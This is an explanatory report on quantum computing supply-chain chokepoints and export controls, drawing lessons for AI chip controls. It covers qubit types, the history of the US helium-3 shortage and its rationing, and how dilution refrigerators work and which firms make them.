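# Chokepoints in the quantum hardware supply chain and what quantum export controls teach about governing AI hardware

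## How quantum computers are built, and what counts as a chokepoint

A quantum computer stores and processes information in the states of very small or very cold physical systems, such as single atoms, particles of light or electrical circuits without resistance. A large enough one should be able to do a few things that no ordinary computer can do in a practical time, including breaking widely used encryption and simulating molecules, but it would have no advantage for most tasks. Companies and laboratories now build small quantum computers from parts and materials that few firms supply: refrigerators that reach thousandths of a degree above absolute zero, the rare gas helium-3 that those refrigerators need, lasers of unusually pure color, and electronics that work in deep cold. Since 2020, the United States and several of its partners have restricted exports of many of these parts, while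 China has developed its own suppliers and restricted exports of materials in return. Governments now apply similar restrictions to the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI), so the quantum case is relevant beyond its own small industry.

### Qubits and why they need shelter

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can hold a combination of the two, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, with |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|², and destroys the combination. Several qubits can also become entangled, meaning that their joint state can't be described one qubit at a time. Fully describing n entangled qubits takes up to 2ⁿ numbers, which is about a thousand for ten qubits and about a million billion for fifty. Quantum algorithms arrange their operations so that the numbers attached to wrong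 answers cancel while those attached to right answers grow.

This works only while the qubits stay isolated. Heat, vibration and stray electromagnetic fields disturb a quantum state and can destroy it, as Vidal Bustamante and Burke explain in *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026), a supply-chain study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Physicists call this loss decoherence. A qubit's coherence time is how long it keeps its quantum state.

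The energy gap between a superconducting qubit's two states typically matches a microwave signal of about 5 gigahertz, which corresponds to a temperature of roughly 0.24 kelvin (kelvins count degrees above absolute zero). At 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, heat alone would put the qubit in its upper state almost half the time and destroy any stored information. At 0.02 kelvin (20 millikelvin), the chance falls, in principle, to about six in a million. Superconducting quantum computers therefore run at around 20 millikelvin, the figure that *Metrology for Quantum Hardware Standardization* (2026) gives.

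### The main types of machine

Some quantum computers use manufactured qubits, such as superconducting or silicon ones, and progress with these depends on precise manufacturing. Others use atoms as qubits. Atoms of the same isotope are identical, which *Low Vibration Closed-Cycle Flow Cryostat for Ion-Cavity Experiments* (2026) cites as an advantage of atomic machines, so builders of these machines work mainly on holding and controlling the atoms.

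IBM, Google and the Chinese firm Origin Quantum build superconducting machines. Each qubit is a microscopic circuit in a thin film of aluminum, niobium or tantalum, metals that carry current without resistance when cold enough. Operations take nanoseconds, and the fabrication methods come from the chip industry, which is largely why *Quantum Computing* (2026) ranks this type as the leading one for the near term. The main weakness is a short coherence time, which tiny defects in the films reduce further. Intel and the Australian firm Diraq instead make each qubit from the spin of a single electron in a silicon structure. Spin is a magnetic property with two states. Silicon-spin machines could in time borrow even more from chipmaking, but they have fewer qubits so far. Both types of qubit sit inside a dilution refrigerator, which reaches millikelvin temperatures by mixing helium-3 into ordinary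 helium.

In a trapped-ion machine, such as IonQ's or Quantinuum's, electromagnetic fields hold charged atoms in a vacuum while lasers carry out the operations and read the results. Neutral-atom machines, from firms such as QuEra and the French company Pasqal, also use focused laser light to hold the atoms. Lasers slow the atoms until their motion corresponds to millionths of a kelvin, but the apparatus around them can stay near room temperature. *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms* (2025) credits trapped ions with long coherence times and record-low error rates. However, *The Role of Quantum Computing in Advancing Scientific High-Performance Computing* (2025) notes that both kinds of machine run slower operations than superconducting machines and are hard to scale up.

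Photonic machines, which PsiQuantum and Xanadu are developing, send single particles of light through circuits on a chip. The light needs no cooling, but the detectors that count the particles must be cooled to a few kelvin or slightly below one kelvin, for which ordinary helium is enough. A smaller group of firms works with color centers, atom-sized defects in diamond that lasers can control near room temperature.

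Vidal Bustamante and Burke rate how much each type of quantum computer depends on three families of technology. They rate a family "core" if the machine cannot work without it, and "supporting" if it helps, often more as machines grow.

| Type of machine | Extreme cold | Lasers and optics | Special materials and fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | Core | Supporting | Core |
| Silicon spin | Core | Supporting | Core |
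| Trapped ion | Limited or unnecessary | Core | Supporting |
| Neutral atom | Limited or unnecessary | Core | Supporting |
| Photonic | Core | Core | Core |
| Color center | Limited or unnecessary | Core | Core |

No column is marked "core" for every type of machine. A country that lost all access to deep-cold equipment could not run superconducting, silicon-spin or photonic machines, but its laboratories could still work with ions and atoms. Losing precision lasers would have roughly the opposite effect, since superconducting machines use light mainly for testing and calibration. The materials column covers niobium films for one type, purified silicon-28 for another, and lithium niobate wafers for optical chips, so withholding any one of them would leave several types unaffected.

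A single input matters to fewer types of quantum computer than a whole category of inputs does. Helium-3, for example, is essential to only two of the six types. Harjani and Sharma (2022), in *Will Quantum Supply Chains Fall Victim to Geopolitics?*, also found that the two types most prominent at the time needed different inputs. Superconducting machines needed helium-3, dilution refrigerators and special resonators, while trapped-ion machines needed purified ytterbium and sapphire wafers.

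This conclusion needs two qualifications. First, some parts are used in more than one type of machine. The cooling racks for photonic machines use the same compressors and several of the same cooler components as dilution refrigerators, so a restriction on those parts would affect more types than one on helium-3. Every type also needs control electronics, which the CNAS comparison leaves out, although the signals differ by type. Second, a team that has spent ten years on superconducting circuits cannot switch to trapped ions in a few months, so losing one input can ruin a company or laboratory while the country's wider program survives.

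### Three tests for a chokepoint

For export policy, a chokepoint is an input that few suppliers make, that buyers cannot soon replace, and that a government can withhold. Many scarce inputs fail at least one of these conditions. Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted helium-3 supplies and delayed some quantum projects, but Harjani and Sharma attribute this more to existing weaknesses in global markets than to any contest over quantum technology. The CNAS study also lists the lack of millikelvin coolers big enough for very large machines as a vulnerability, but no government can withhold these coolers because nobody makes them yet.

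The second condition needs the most care because substitution time is easy to confuse with lead time. Substitution time is how long a buyer who has lost an input needs to make or find a working replacement, while lead time is the wait for an order from a willing seller. Vidal Bustamante and Burke put the average lead time for a dilution refrigerator at six to nine months. That figure reflects how busy the manufacturers are and doesn't show much about how long a buyer cut off from all of them would need.

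The refrigerator is a good test case. In 2022 Harjani and Sharma named only Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as commercial producers. Four years later, in *The Quantum Industrial Base*, an interview with Vidal Bustamante for the China newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, co-host Zachary Yerushalmi counted three credible Western suppliers: Bluefors of Finland, Oxford Instruments of Britain and Maybell of the United States. He thought only two of them were credible at scale. Judged by the number of suppliers, the refrigerator was a chokepoint throughout this period, at least for buyers who wanted Western machines.

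Refrigerators look less like a chokepoint when judged by substitution time. By Yerushalmi's account, China went from having no makers to having more than the rest of the world combined within a couple of years. Vidal Bustamante answered that the Chinese firms did not seem to be building in volume, and that they had made enough refrigerators for leading laboratories to continue with their prototypes, but certainly not hundreds, and had not reached the level of Bluefors or Maybell. Both accounts can be right, because a laboratory that needs one or two refrigerators had a short substitution time, while a company planning a machine that needs a building full of them still faces a long one. Whether an input is a chokepoint can therefore depend on how many units the buyer needs.

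No single government could cut off the supply of dilution refrigerators. Finland has authority over Bluefors, Britain over Oxford Instruments and the United States over Maybell, so if one country refuses a buyer, the buyer can try another. An input with suppliers in three countries works as a chokepoint only if all three act together.

### Why governments want to withhold quantum hardware

The usual reason for controlling quantum hardware is code-breaking. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect most sensitive communications, and both rely on arithmetic that ordinary computers cannot reverse at the sizes in use. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. A quantum computer with enough reliable qubits could solve such problems quickly. Ferrazzini (2025) reports in *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* that leading analysts expect such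 a machine around 2035, but stresses that the danger begins earlier, because a state can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The US standards agency NIST has selected new encryption methods meant to resist quantum attack, but they do not protect messages already recorded.

The other reason is military sensing. Devices that use quantum effects can measure time, gravity and magnetic fields very precisely. Ferrazzini lists submarine detection, navigation without GPS and the search for hidden underground structures among the expected uses. Sensors are closer to deployment than code-breaking computers, and many need the same stable lasers and kinds of atoms as atomic computers, so a restriction on those lasers affects both.

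The code-breaking argument has a gap because it concerns a future machine, while today's restrictions apply to the parts of present ones. Vidal Bustamante expects the supply chain of a computer able to break encryption to look quite different from the current one, and says that "nobody has control over a supply chain that doesn't yet exist." If that is right, controls on today's inputs can slow a rival's research and learning, but they don't guarantee control over the parts that will matter in 2035.

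### The instruments of control

Export control is mostly a system of licenses. A seller who wants to ship a restricted item abroad must first apply to the government for a license, which the government may grant, refuse or grant with conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs this system.

Under a list-based control, officials write a technical description of an item, often with a performance threshold, and any product that fits it needs a license for the destinations the rule covers, whoever the buyer is. The European Union keeps such a list for dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. In September 2026 it added semiconductor equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (The Brussels Times, 2026). List-based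 controls suit goods that are easy to describe and made by few firms, but they also restrict harmless buyers, and a manufacturer can design a product that falls just under the threshold.

An end-user control requires a license for sales to a named buyer or for a type of use, so even goods on no control list can need one. The best-known example is the Entity List, the US register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive US-controlled goods. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, explain that the list dates from February 1997 and was first used to warn exporters about organizations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. Terms vary by organization, but BIS most often presumes that it will refuse a license. In November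 2021 the United States added eight Chinese quantum technology companies to the list. Because the control applies to a name, a buyer can try to purchase through another company, so BIS has also listed addresses that it considers likely points of diversion.

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) treat it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled design drawings to a visiting researcher in Colorado may need the same permission as mailing them overseas. Naturalized citizens and permanent residents of the United States are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed exports* page. The rule burdens quantum laboratories, which recruit from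 many countries. When BIS issued new quantum controls in September 2024, it asked specifically for comments on how deemed exports should work in this field.

Most national control lists are based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, which in 1996 replaced COCOM, the Western bloc's Cold War export-control body. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page, its 42 members agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, and each member then decides alone which licenses to grant. China is not a member, but Russia is, and because members make all decisions by consensus, a single government can keep an item off the lists.

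That rule explains the spread of plurilateral controls, which are matching controls that willing states adopt outside any consensus body. The US rule of September 2024 on quantum and semiconductor items is an example. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor Additive Manufacturing and Quantum Computing Items*, a law firm's summary, describes worldwide license requirements and an exemption, License Exception IEC, which eases trade with countries that have comparable controls. Each partner still has to pass its own law, and no common body can make it update its controls when the list changes.

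### Why AI policy looks at the same tools

A trained AI model is a file, and copying it costs almost nothing. The chips that train it are physical goods that have to cross borders, so governments use the same kinds of export controls on them as on quantum hardware. Sometimes they use the same rule for both. In *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies*, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs interprets the September 2024 rule, including its controls on quantum items, as aimed largely at the AI capabilities of China and other adversaries.

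The most recent US rule on AI chips, in force since November 19, 2026, combines several of these tools. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the license requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It also restricts how chips are used. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this restriction covers data centers that rent out "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign companies that help others evade the rule risk being added to the Entity List.

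## Helium-3: from weapons by-product to federal rationing, 1950s to 2013

Helium-3 became scarce in 2008, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with quantum computers. It is a form of helium with one neutron in its nucleus instead of the usual two, and it makes up about 1.37 parts per million of natural helium, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Helium-3 Shortage* (2011). For decades nobody thought it worth separating from natural helium, because the nuclear weapons programs of the United States and Russia produced it as a by-product.

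### How tritium turns into helium-3

Nuclear warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases their explosive power. A tritium nucleus has one proton and two neutrons. When it decays, one neutron becomes a proton, which leaves a nucleus of helium-3. Half of any quantity decays in 12.32 years, so a mass M₀ shrinks after t years to

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(−t/12.32)

One kilogram of tritium yields about 400 liters of helium-3 in its first year. About 5.5 percent of the tritium, or 55 grams, decays into almost exactly the same weight of helium-3. At 3.016 grams per mole, this is about 18 moles, and a mole of gas fills 22.4 liters at 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure. The annual yield falls as the tritium decays, to about 230 liters in the eleventh year and 130 in the twenty-first. In total, the kilogram eventually yields about 7,400 liters.

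Nobody can speed up tritium's decay into helium-3. The Congressional Research Service calculated that if the United States had started making a fixed extra amount of tritium every year to get more helium-3, the extra helium-3 would have taken about 12 years to reach half of its eventual rate and about 41 years to reach 90 percent. It would have cost $11,000 to $18,000 per liter. The government could sell helium-3 for $40 to $85 per liter only because the weapons budget had already paid for the tritium. Supply therefore depended on how much tritium the warheads needed, whatever the demand for helium-3.

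The calculation also works in reverse, so anyone who knows that a stockpile gives off 8,000 liters of helium-3 a year can work out that it holds roughly 20 kilograms of tritium. The size of the US tritium stockpile is secret, so the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the warheads, generally treated its helium-3 stock and extraction rate as classified too. *Managing Critical Isotopes* (2011), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), attributes this explanation to NNSA officials. The secrecy later made the shortage much harder to see.

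### Supply and demand before 2008

From the 1950s the United States made tritium in reactors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Tritium decays into helium-3, which weakens a warhead as it builds up, so technicians had to remove it regularly. For years they vented it as waste. From about 1980 the Energy Department sold it through its Isotope Program, which supplies rare isotopes to hospitals, industry and researchers.

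The Department of Energy shut down its last tritium reactor in 1988 for safety reasons. The Cold War was ending, and tritium from dismantled warheads could supply the remaining ones. But without new production, the existing tritium would produce less helium-3 each year, and by 2010 only about 29 percent as much as in 1988. Production resumed in 2003 at a power reactor in Tennessee, but on a small scale.

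The stock of helium-3 still grew, from roughly 140,000 liters in 1990 to 235,000 liters in 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service. Users wanted only about 8,000 liters a year. From about 1995 to 2001 the department sold none, because it was saving the gas for a planned accelerator that would have turned helium-3 back into tritium. When that plan fell through, the government had a large stock and little apparent use for it.

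Demand for helium-3 rose after the attacks of September 11, 2001, because the gas can be used to detect plutonium. Plutonium emits neutrons, which helium-3 absorbs very well. When a neutron strikes a helium-3 nucleus inside a detector's metal tube, it produces charged particles that the instrument registers. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) installed more than 1,400 portal monitors, large detectors that screen vehicles and cargo, at US ports and border crossings. Each held about 50 liters of helium-3. The Energy Department and the Pentagon placed others abroad. The Spallation Neutron Source, a physics facility in Tennessee, took more than 34,000 liters in a single transfer in 2008. Oil companies and lung-imaging researchers also wanted the gas.

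Between 2003 and 2009 the government sold or transferred almost 210,000 liters, an average of about 30,000 a year, according to GAO. NNSA could extract only 8,000 to 10,000 liters a year. In a normal market, a rising price would have revealed the gap, but the auction price stayed between $40 and $85 per liter. Only two companies bid, and officials set the minimum price to cover the costs of extraction and sale.

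| | Before the shortage | During the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| US stock | About 235,000 liters (2001) | About 50,000 liters (2010) |
| New US supply per year | Somewhat above 8,000 liters (before 2001) | 8,000 to 10,000 liters |
| Demand per year | About 8,000 liters (before 2001) | 60,000 to 80,000 liters (2008) |
| Russian gas entering the US market | About 25,000 liters a year (2004 to 2008) | Exports suspended |
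| Federal price per liter | $40 to $85 | $365 to $600 (2009 and 2010) |
| Price outside the federal system | $100 to $200 | $2,000 or more |

The demand figures are rough. Linde, the company that purified nearly all US helium-3, estimated 2008 demand at almost 60,000 liters, while the Congressional Research Service put it at about 80,000. A federal group projected 213,000 liters for fiscal year 2009. Some analysts seem to have measured the gas at different pressures, which changes the number of liters. Even the lowest estimate was six times the annual supply.

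### Why officials noticed so late

The Isotope Program sold helium-3 without knowing how much was left, and NNSA, which did know, did not follow the market. Before each auction, the two offices agreed on an amount and a minimum price but never discussed how fast the stock was shrinking. Isotope Program officials told GAO that they sold helium-3 only as a courtesy to NNSA, and NNSA officials said that looking after helium-3 was not part of their mission.

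The Isotope Program forecast demand by counting telephone inquiries. In 2008 it recorded nine calls for a total of 1,226 liters, about 2 percent of Linde's estimate of demand for that year. It did not ask Linde about demand until after the shortage was public knowledge.

Warnings from outside came late too. *Caught by Surprise* (2010), the record of an April hearing by the House Committee on Science and Technology, includes testimony from William Hagan, who ran the DHS office for nuclear detection. In 2006, as Hagan's office prepared to buy up to 1,500 advanced portal monitors, it asked the Energy Department about helium-3 and was told of no problem. The detector maker GE Reuter-Stokes learned of a possible shortage in May 2008 and warned federal agencies that summer. In August NNSA made its large transfer to the Spallation Neutron Source and told the Isotope Program only afterward. In September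 the two offices renewed their sales agreement for five years, again without discussing the size of the stock. The Energy Department suspended the auctions that month.

At the hearing, William Brinkman, who headed the Energy Department's Office of Science, said in partial defense that Russia's large helium-3 sales had made the supply hard to judge until they dried up around 2008. Those sales may explain why buyers felt safe, but not why the owner of the US stock failed to notice that about three times as much gas was leaving as arriving.

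The Energy Department also disputed GAO's account of its duties, saying that looking after stockpiles of weapons by-products had never been the Isotope Program's job. GAO answered that the department still had not said whose job it was.

### How the government rationed the gas

In March 2009 the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments formed a joint team, which decided that nobody would receive more helium-3 without agreement among the agencies. In July the White House's National Security Staff took over, with a committee that also included the Commerce and State departments. The committee ended the auctions and ranked the uses of the gas:

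1. Uses with no alternative to helium-3, such as research at extremely low temperatures.
2. Detection of nuclear material at foreign ports and borders.
3. Programs on which the government had already spent heavily, such as the Spallation Neutron Source.

It stopped supplying gas for portal monitors inside the United States and refused any new use that would add to demand.

Each group of users applied through a "champion," an official who checked requests against the policy and passed them to the committee. Approved buyers ordered from Linde, which ran the only US plant licensed to remove traces of tritium from the gas. Linde confirmed each order with the champion before shipping. The price was $450 per liter in 2009 and $365 in 2010, and medical-grade gas cost more. In 2011 the price rose to $600 for federal agencies and their grant holders, and to $1,000 for companies.

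The agencies' stated needs fell quickly once they had to justify them. Guidance from the joint team reduced their first estimate for fiscal year 2010 from 76,330 liters to 16,549, and a second review reduced it to 14,557.

| Use or agency (liters) | Allocated, 2010 | Used, 2010 | Allocated, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA | 5,150 | 5,098 | 5,791 |
| Low-temperature research | 1,800 | 452 | 700 |
| Lung imaging (National Institutes of Health) | 1,800 | 260 | 1,400 |
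| Defense Department | 1,530 | 1,530 | 3,521 |
| Oil and gas industry | 1,000 | 695 | 1,000 |
| Homeland Security | 772 | 438 | 1,218 |
| All others | 1,173 | 948 | 1,664 |
| Total | 13,225 | 9,421 | 15,294 |

By the committee hearing in April 2010, the United States had almost stopped exporting helium-3. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses helium-3 detectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material, to look for other suppliers. A Japanese nuclear fuel plant that had asked for 2,800 liters for its safeguards received 1,000. Canada needed special permission to bring in a mobile detector for the Vancouver Olympics. The United States was withholding the gas because it had too little, but the effect on a foreign laboratory was much like that of an export control. Russia, the other main supplier, had told US vendors that it was keeping its gas for domestic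 use.

### What low-temperature laboratories received

Low-temperature physics had the first claim on helium-3 because dilution refrigerators cannot work without it. William Halperin, a physicist at Northwestern University, told the House Committee on Science and Technology that researchers in the field had bought an average of 3,500 liters a year worldwide between 1999 and 2009, and that purchases were growing about 12 percent a year. The US allocation of 1,800 liters for 2010 was about half that worldwide average, so it was not obviously too small.

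Halperin needed 20 liters of helium-3 and had heard nothing from the distributor in five months. The order would have cost $7,300 at the 2010 federal price. On the open market, where Halperin had found prices of up to $2,000 per liter, it would have cost as much as $40,000, well beyond the laboratory's budget. Halperin said young scientists were especially vulnerable to the shortage. Refrigerator makers also had trouble getting helium-3. Oxford Instruments could not get it from its supplier in 2009, and the US firm Janis Research had received no delivery despite a guaranteed allocation.

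The gas for research was still at the purification plant in April, more than halfway through the fiscal year. This delay probably explains much of the gap between the 1,800 liters allocated and the 452 used, although GAO does not give a reason. The government's ranking was sensible, but all of the gas had to pass through one company's plant.

### Which uses could switch

Portal monitors were the easiest to change because they have plenty of room inside and only need to detect that neutrons are present. Boron trifluoride gas, an old alternative, worked but is toxic, which made shipping and handling difficult. National laboratories and companies also tested tubes lined with boron, glass fibers containing lithium, coated plastic fibers and a new type of crystal. GE Reuter-Stokes expected to take its boron-lined detector from first concept to production in 18 months, by July 2010. Brinkman estimated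 that such systems would need two or three more years of development before agencies could deploy them abroad.

Other users had fewer options. Oil-well instruments must fit into a narrow pipe and survive heat and violent shaking, and ThruBit, a small well-logging company, testified that it could not afford to develop a substitute. For lung imaging, xenon-129 could replace helium-3 in perhaps a third of studies, according to Jason Woods, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis. GE's Tom Anderson thought replacing helium-3 in security, oil exploration, nuclear safeguards and neutron research might take as many as six technologies. Helium-3 had no substitute in the coldest refrigerators.

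Replacing helium-3 also risked creating a supply problem with another isotope. Some of the new detectors need lithium-6, and NNSA controls its supply. When an Isotope Program official asked how much there was, NNSA at first replied that the figure was classified but that there was enough. The Department of Energy later estimated future demand and set aside a stockpile.

### Ownership and substitutes

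In 2009 helium-3 met all three tests for a chokepoint, at least for low-temperature research. Two governments supplied nearly all of it, laboratories had no replacement, and either government could withhold it. It failed the second test for portal monitors, where it could be replaced within a few years.

The rationing was simple because the government owned the gas it was rationing and could choose not to sell it. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the White House committee had no specific legal authority, but the committee did not need much. With a privately owned material, officials would have needed powers to direct sales, and the owners could have challenged them. The committee controlled only the federal supply, so private holdings, recycled gas and imports still went to whoever would pay.

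Government ownership also helps explain why the problem went unnoticed. The government sold helium-3 cheaply because its weapons program had already covered the cost, and it kept the size of the stock secret to protect that program. A commercial owner would have had more reason to track its inventory and raise the price. But a higher price alone would not have produced much more gas, since the supply depended on tritium decay, and it would have priced out laboratories like Halperin's. The best argument for rationing is that it protected small users who had no alternative, though slow deliveries weakened that protection.

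The availability of substitutes probably mattered even more. Brinkman testified that portal monitors accounted for up to 80 percent of projected future demand. Cutting the agencies' original 2010 estimate by 80 percent leaves about 15,000 liters, close to the 14,557 they settled on, so denying helium-3 to portal monitors could account for nearly the whole reduction. This did little immediate harm, because DHS had enough finished monitors to last through 2011. If low-temperature research had been the main user, the same ranking would have given most of the demand top priority, and the committee would have had to choose among laboratories.

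Even with these advantages, rationed allocations of 13,000 to 15,000 liters a year still exceeded the 8,000 to 10,000 liters of new supply. The Energy Department estimated in 2011 that its measures had delayed the exhaustion of US helium-3 from 2011 to 2017 or 2018, which gave it time to develop substitutes and negotiate for gas from Canadian reactors. The DOE Isotope Program's *Supply and Demand of Helium-3 (He-3)*, an undated web page, now describes that shortage as mitigated and forecasts that the department will meet important federal needs for several decades. That forecast does not cover private buyers such as quantum computing companies.

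The department was slower to fix the gap in responsibility that had hidden the shortage. In 2013 another GAO review titled *Managing Critical Isotopes* looked at lithium-7, which many nuclear power plants rely on. It found that no entity had taken responsibility for assessing and managing the risks to that supply either.

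## Dilution refrigerators: how they work and why few firms make them

Dilution refrigerators cool by moving helium-3 atoms from one liquid into another, which absorbs heat for as long as the pumps run. *Low-temperature environments for quantum computation and quantum simulation* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the alternatives and found none that suits superconducting or silicon-spin qubits. Evaporating liquid helium-3 reaches only about 300 millikelvin. Magnetic cooling with special salts gets almost as cold as a dilution refrigerator, but it works in single shots, and the qubits need steady cold.

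### The cooling cycle

Inside a dilution refrigerator's vacuum chamber, metal plates hang one below another, each colder than the one above, and the qubits sit on the lowest.

A pulse-tube cooler chills the upper plates. A room-temperature compressor supplies ordinary helium gas, and a rotating valve connects the cooler alternately to the compressor's high-pressure and low-pressure sides, once or twice a second. Gas entering the cooler passes through a regenerator, a porous filling that absorbs its heat. When the pressure drops, the gas at the cold end expands, becomes colder than when it arrived, and absorbs heat from the surrounding metal. It picks up the heat stored in the regenerator on its way out. Two such stages cool the plates to about 50 and 4 kelvin.

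Pumps feed the helium mixture past these plates, where it loses most of its heat, and then through a very narrow tube, where the drop in pressure helps turn it into liquid. Evaporation cools the liquid further. Below about 0.87 kelvin, it separates into an upper layer of almost pure helium-3 and a lower layer of mostly helium-4, with about 6.6 percent helium-3 dissolved in it.

The useful cooling happens at the boundary between the layers, in a vessel on the lowest plate called the mixing chamber. Helium-3 atoms that cross into the lower layer absorb heat, as evaporating atoms do, and spread out through the helium-4 much like a gas. Ordinary evaporation fades as a liquid gets colder because fewer atoms can escape. But the lower layer can hold about 6 percent helium-3 even at absolute zero, so atoms can keep crossing at temperatures where evaporation has practically stopped.

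The dissolved helium-3 must be removed for the process to continue. A tube leads from the lower layer up to a second vessel, the still, which a small heater keeps at 0.5 to 0.7 kelvin. Helium-3 evaporates far more readily than helium-4 at that temperature, so the pumps draw off nearly pure helium-3, and more flows up from the mixing chamber to replace it. The pumps compress the gas and send it back to the mixing chamber. On the way down, it passes through heat exchangers, where the cold stream flowing up cools it.

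Recirculation makes the machine affordable. A large refrigerator might reasonably circulate one millimole (a thousandth of a mole) of helium-3 per second, or about 1,900 liters of gas a day. Without recovery, one machine would use up a year of new US supply in four or five days. Vidal Bustamante and Burke put the amount a refrigerator holds at 10 to 100 liters. At that flow rate, a machine holding 40 liters would send all of it around the loop about every half hour.

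### Why the last few millikelvins are expensive

A refrigerator's cooling power is the heat it can remove at a stated temperature. For a dilution refrigerator it depends on how much heat the helium-3 carries into the mixing chamber and how much it carries out:

Q = n(95T² − 11Tᵢ²)

Here Q is the cooling power in watts, n is the flow of helium-3 in moles per second, T is the temperature of the mixing chamber and Tᵢ is the temperature of the helium-3 as it arrives, both in kelvins. The numbers 95 and 11 come from the measured heat content of the two liquids. With perfect heat exchangers the helium-3 would arrive exactly as cold as the chamber, and the formula would shrink to

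Q = 84nT²

At one millimole per second and 100 millikelvin, this gives 84 × 0.001 × 0.1², or 840 microwatts. At 20 millikelvin it gives about 34 microwatts. Makers usually quote cooling power at 100 millikelvin, so a buyer who wants to run qubits at 20 millikelvin gets at most one twenty-fifth of the advertised figure. The allied export controls also set their threshold at 100 millikelvin.

Operating at a higher temperature would be cheaper, but the heat would disturb the qubits. The table shows the ideal cooling power alongside the chance that heat alone puts a 5-gigahertz superconducting qubit in its upper state.

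| Temperature | Ideal cooling power at one millimole per second | Chance of upper state from heat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 millikelvin | 840 microwatts | 8 percent |
| 50 millikelvin | 210 microwatts | 0.8 percent |
| 20 millikelvin | 34 microwatts | 6 in a million |
| 10 millikelvin | 8 microwatts | 4 in 100 billion |

Fu and colleagues reported that the best operations on pairs of superconducting qubits had error rates of at most 0.5 percent. At 50 millikelvin, heat would cause errors more often than that. At 20 millikelvin its effect is negligible by comparison, and going down to 10 would lose three-quarters of the remaining cooling power for very little benefit. Silicon-spin qubits may tolerate higher temperatures, since laboratories had operated some above 1 kelvin by 2020, though they too perform better when colder.

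The remaining cooling power is small. Vidal Bustamante and Burke estimate that the most advanced commercial refrigerators provide tens of microwatts and can support around 1,000 qubits, which leaves tens of billionths of a watt for each qubit and its share of the wiring. A pulse-tube cooler removes about 1 watt at 4.2 kelvin, roughly 30,000 times as much as the refrigerator in the example removes at 20 millikelvin. Even a perfect machine would need about 70 watts to move 1 watt of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature, and about 15,000 watts to move it from 20 millikelvin.

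More cooling power at a fixed temperature requires a larger flow of helium-3, and therefore bigger pumps, bigger heat exchangers, more precooling and usually more helium-3 in the loop. The machine in the example would need 25 times its original flow to remove 840 microwatts at 20 millikelvin.

### From Leiden to the cryogen-free machine

Heinz London proposed the principle in the early 1950s, and physicists at Leiden University in the Netherlands built the first working refrigerator in 1964. For about three decades afterward, all such machines were "wet," meaning they used liquid nitrogen and a bath of liquid helium for the first stages of cooling. Laboratories had to keep refilling the helium and needed staff who knew how to handle it.

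Pulse-tube coolers removed that burden once they could reach the temperature of liquid helium, which the first one did in 1994. Experimental "dry" refrigerators, which replace the liquid bath with a mechanical cooler, appeared in the same decade. Over roughly 15 years, according to Fu and colleagues, the cooling power of commercial pulse-tube coolers at 4.2 kelvin grew from about 0.5 to about 2 watts. One watt provides as much cooling as about 30 liters of liquid helium a day. Repeated shortages of ordinary helium since 2006 made dry refrigerators more attractive.

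Dry machines use a lot of electricity and vibrate, but they can run for long periods with little attention. That suited companies, which wanted to keep a processor cold for months without hiring a team of low-temperature physicists. The switch to dry machines also made every new refrigerator dependent on a pulse-tube cooler, another specialized machine that few firms make.

### Who makes the refrigerators

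Bluefors, the Finnish market leader, had been in business for only about 15 years in 2023. Vidal Bustamante and Burke credit it with more than 65 percent of the world market. That figure is an informed estimate from interviews with company executives in July 2025 and January 2026, with no published sales data to support it. The other Western manufacturers are much smaller.

| Maker | Location | Position |
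|---|---|---|
| Bluefors | Finland, with a plant in Syracuse, New York | Market leader; also owns the leading pulse-tube maker |
| Quantum Design Oxford | United Kingdom | Former Oxford Instruments business, now under a US owner |
| Maybell Quantum | Colorado | Newer firm that promotes compact machines |
| FormFactor | Colorado | Owner of the former Janis refrigerator line; also makes probe stations for testing chips |
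| Leiden Cryogenics | Netherlands | Custom research systems |
| CryoConcept | France | Compact designs; part of Air Liquide |
| ZeroPoint | Canada | Small supplier |

The descriptions of the smaller European firms are based on *Quantum Ecosystem*, an industry guide by the consultancy PostQuantum. The guide also repeats Maybell's claim that its refrigerators support three times as many qubits as competing systems in a tenth of the space. Several Chinese firms also make refrigerators, so far mostly for Chinese laboratories.

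Analysts count the "main" suppliers differently because they use different cutoffs. Narang and Levine (2025), in *The Supply Chain Chokepoints in Quantum*, named Bluefors, Oxford Instruments and Janis as the dominant three and called Maybell an emerging player. On ChinaTalk a few months later, Maybell had replaced Janis in the top three. All the lists include Bluefors and Oxford Instruments.

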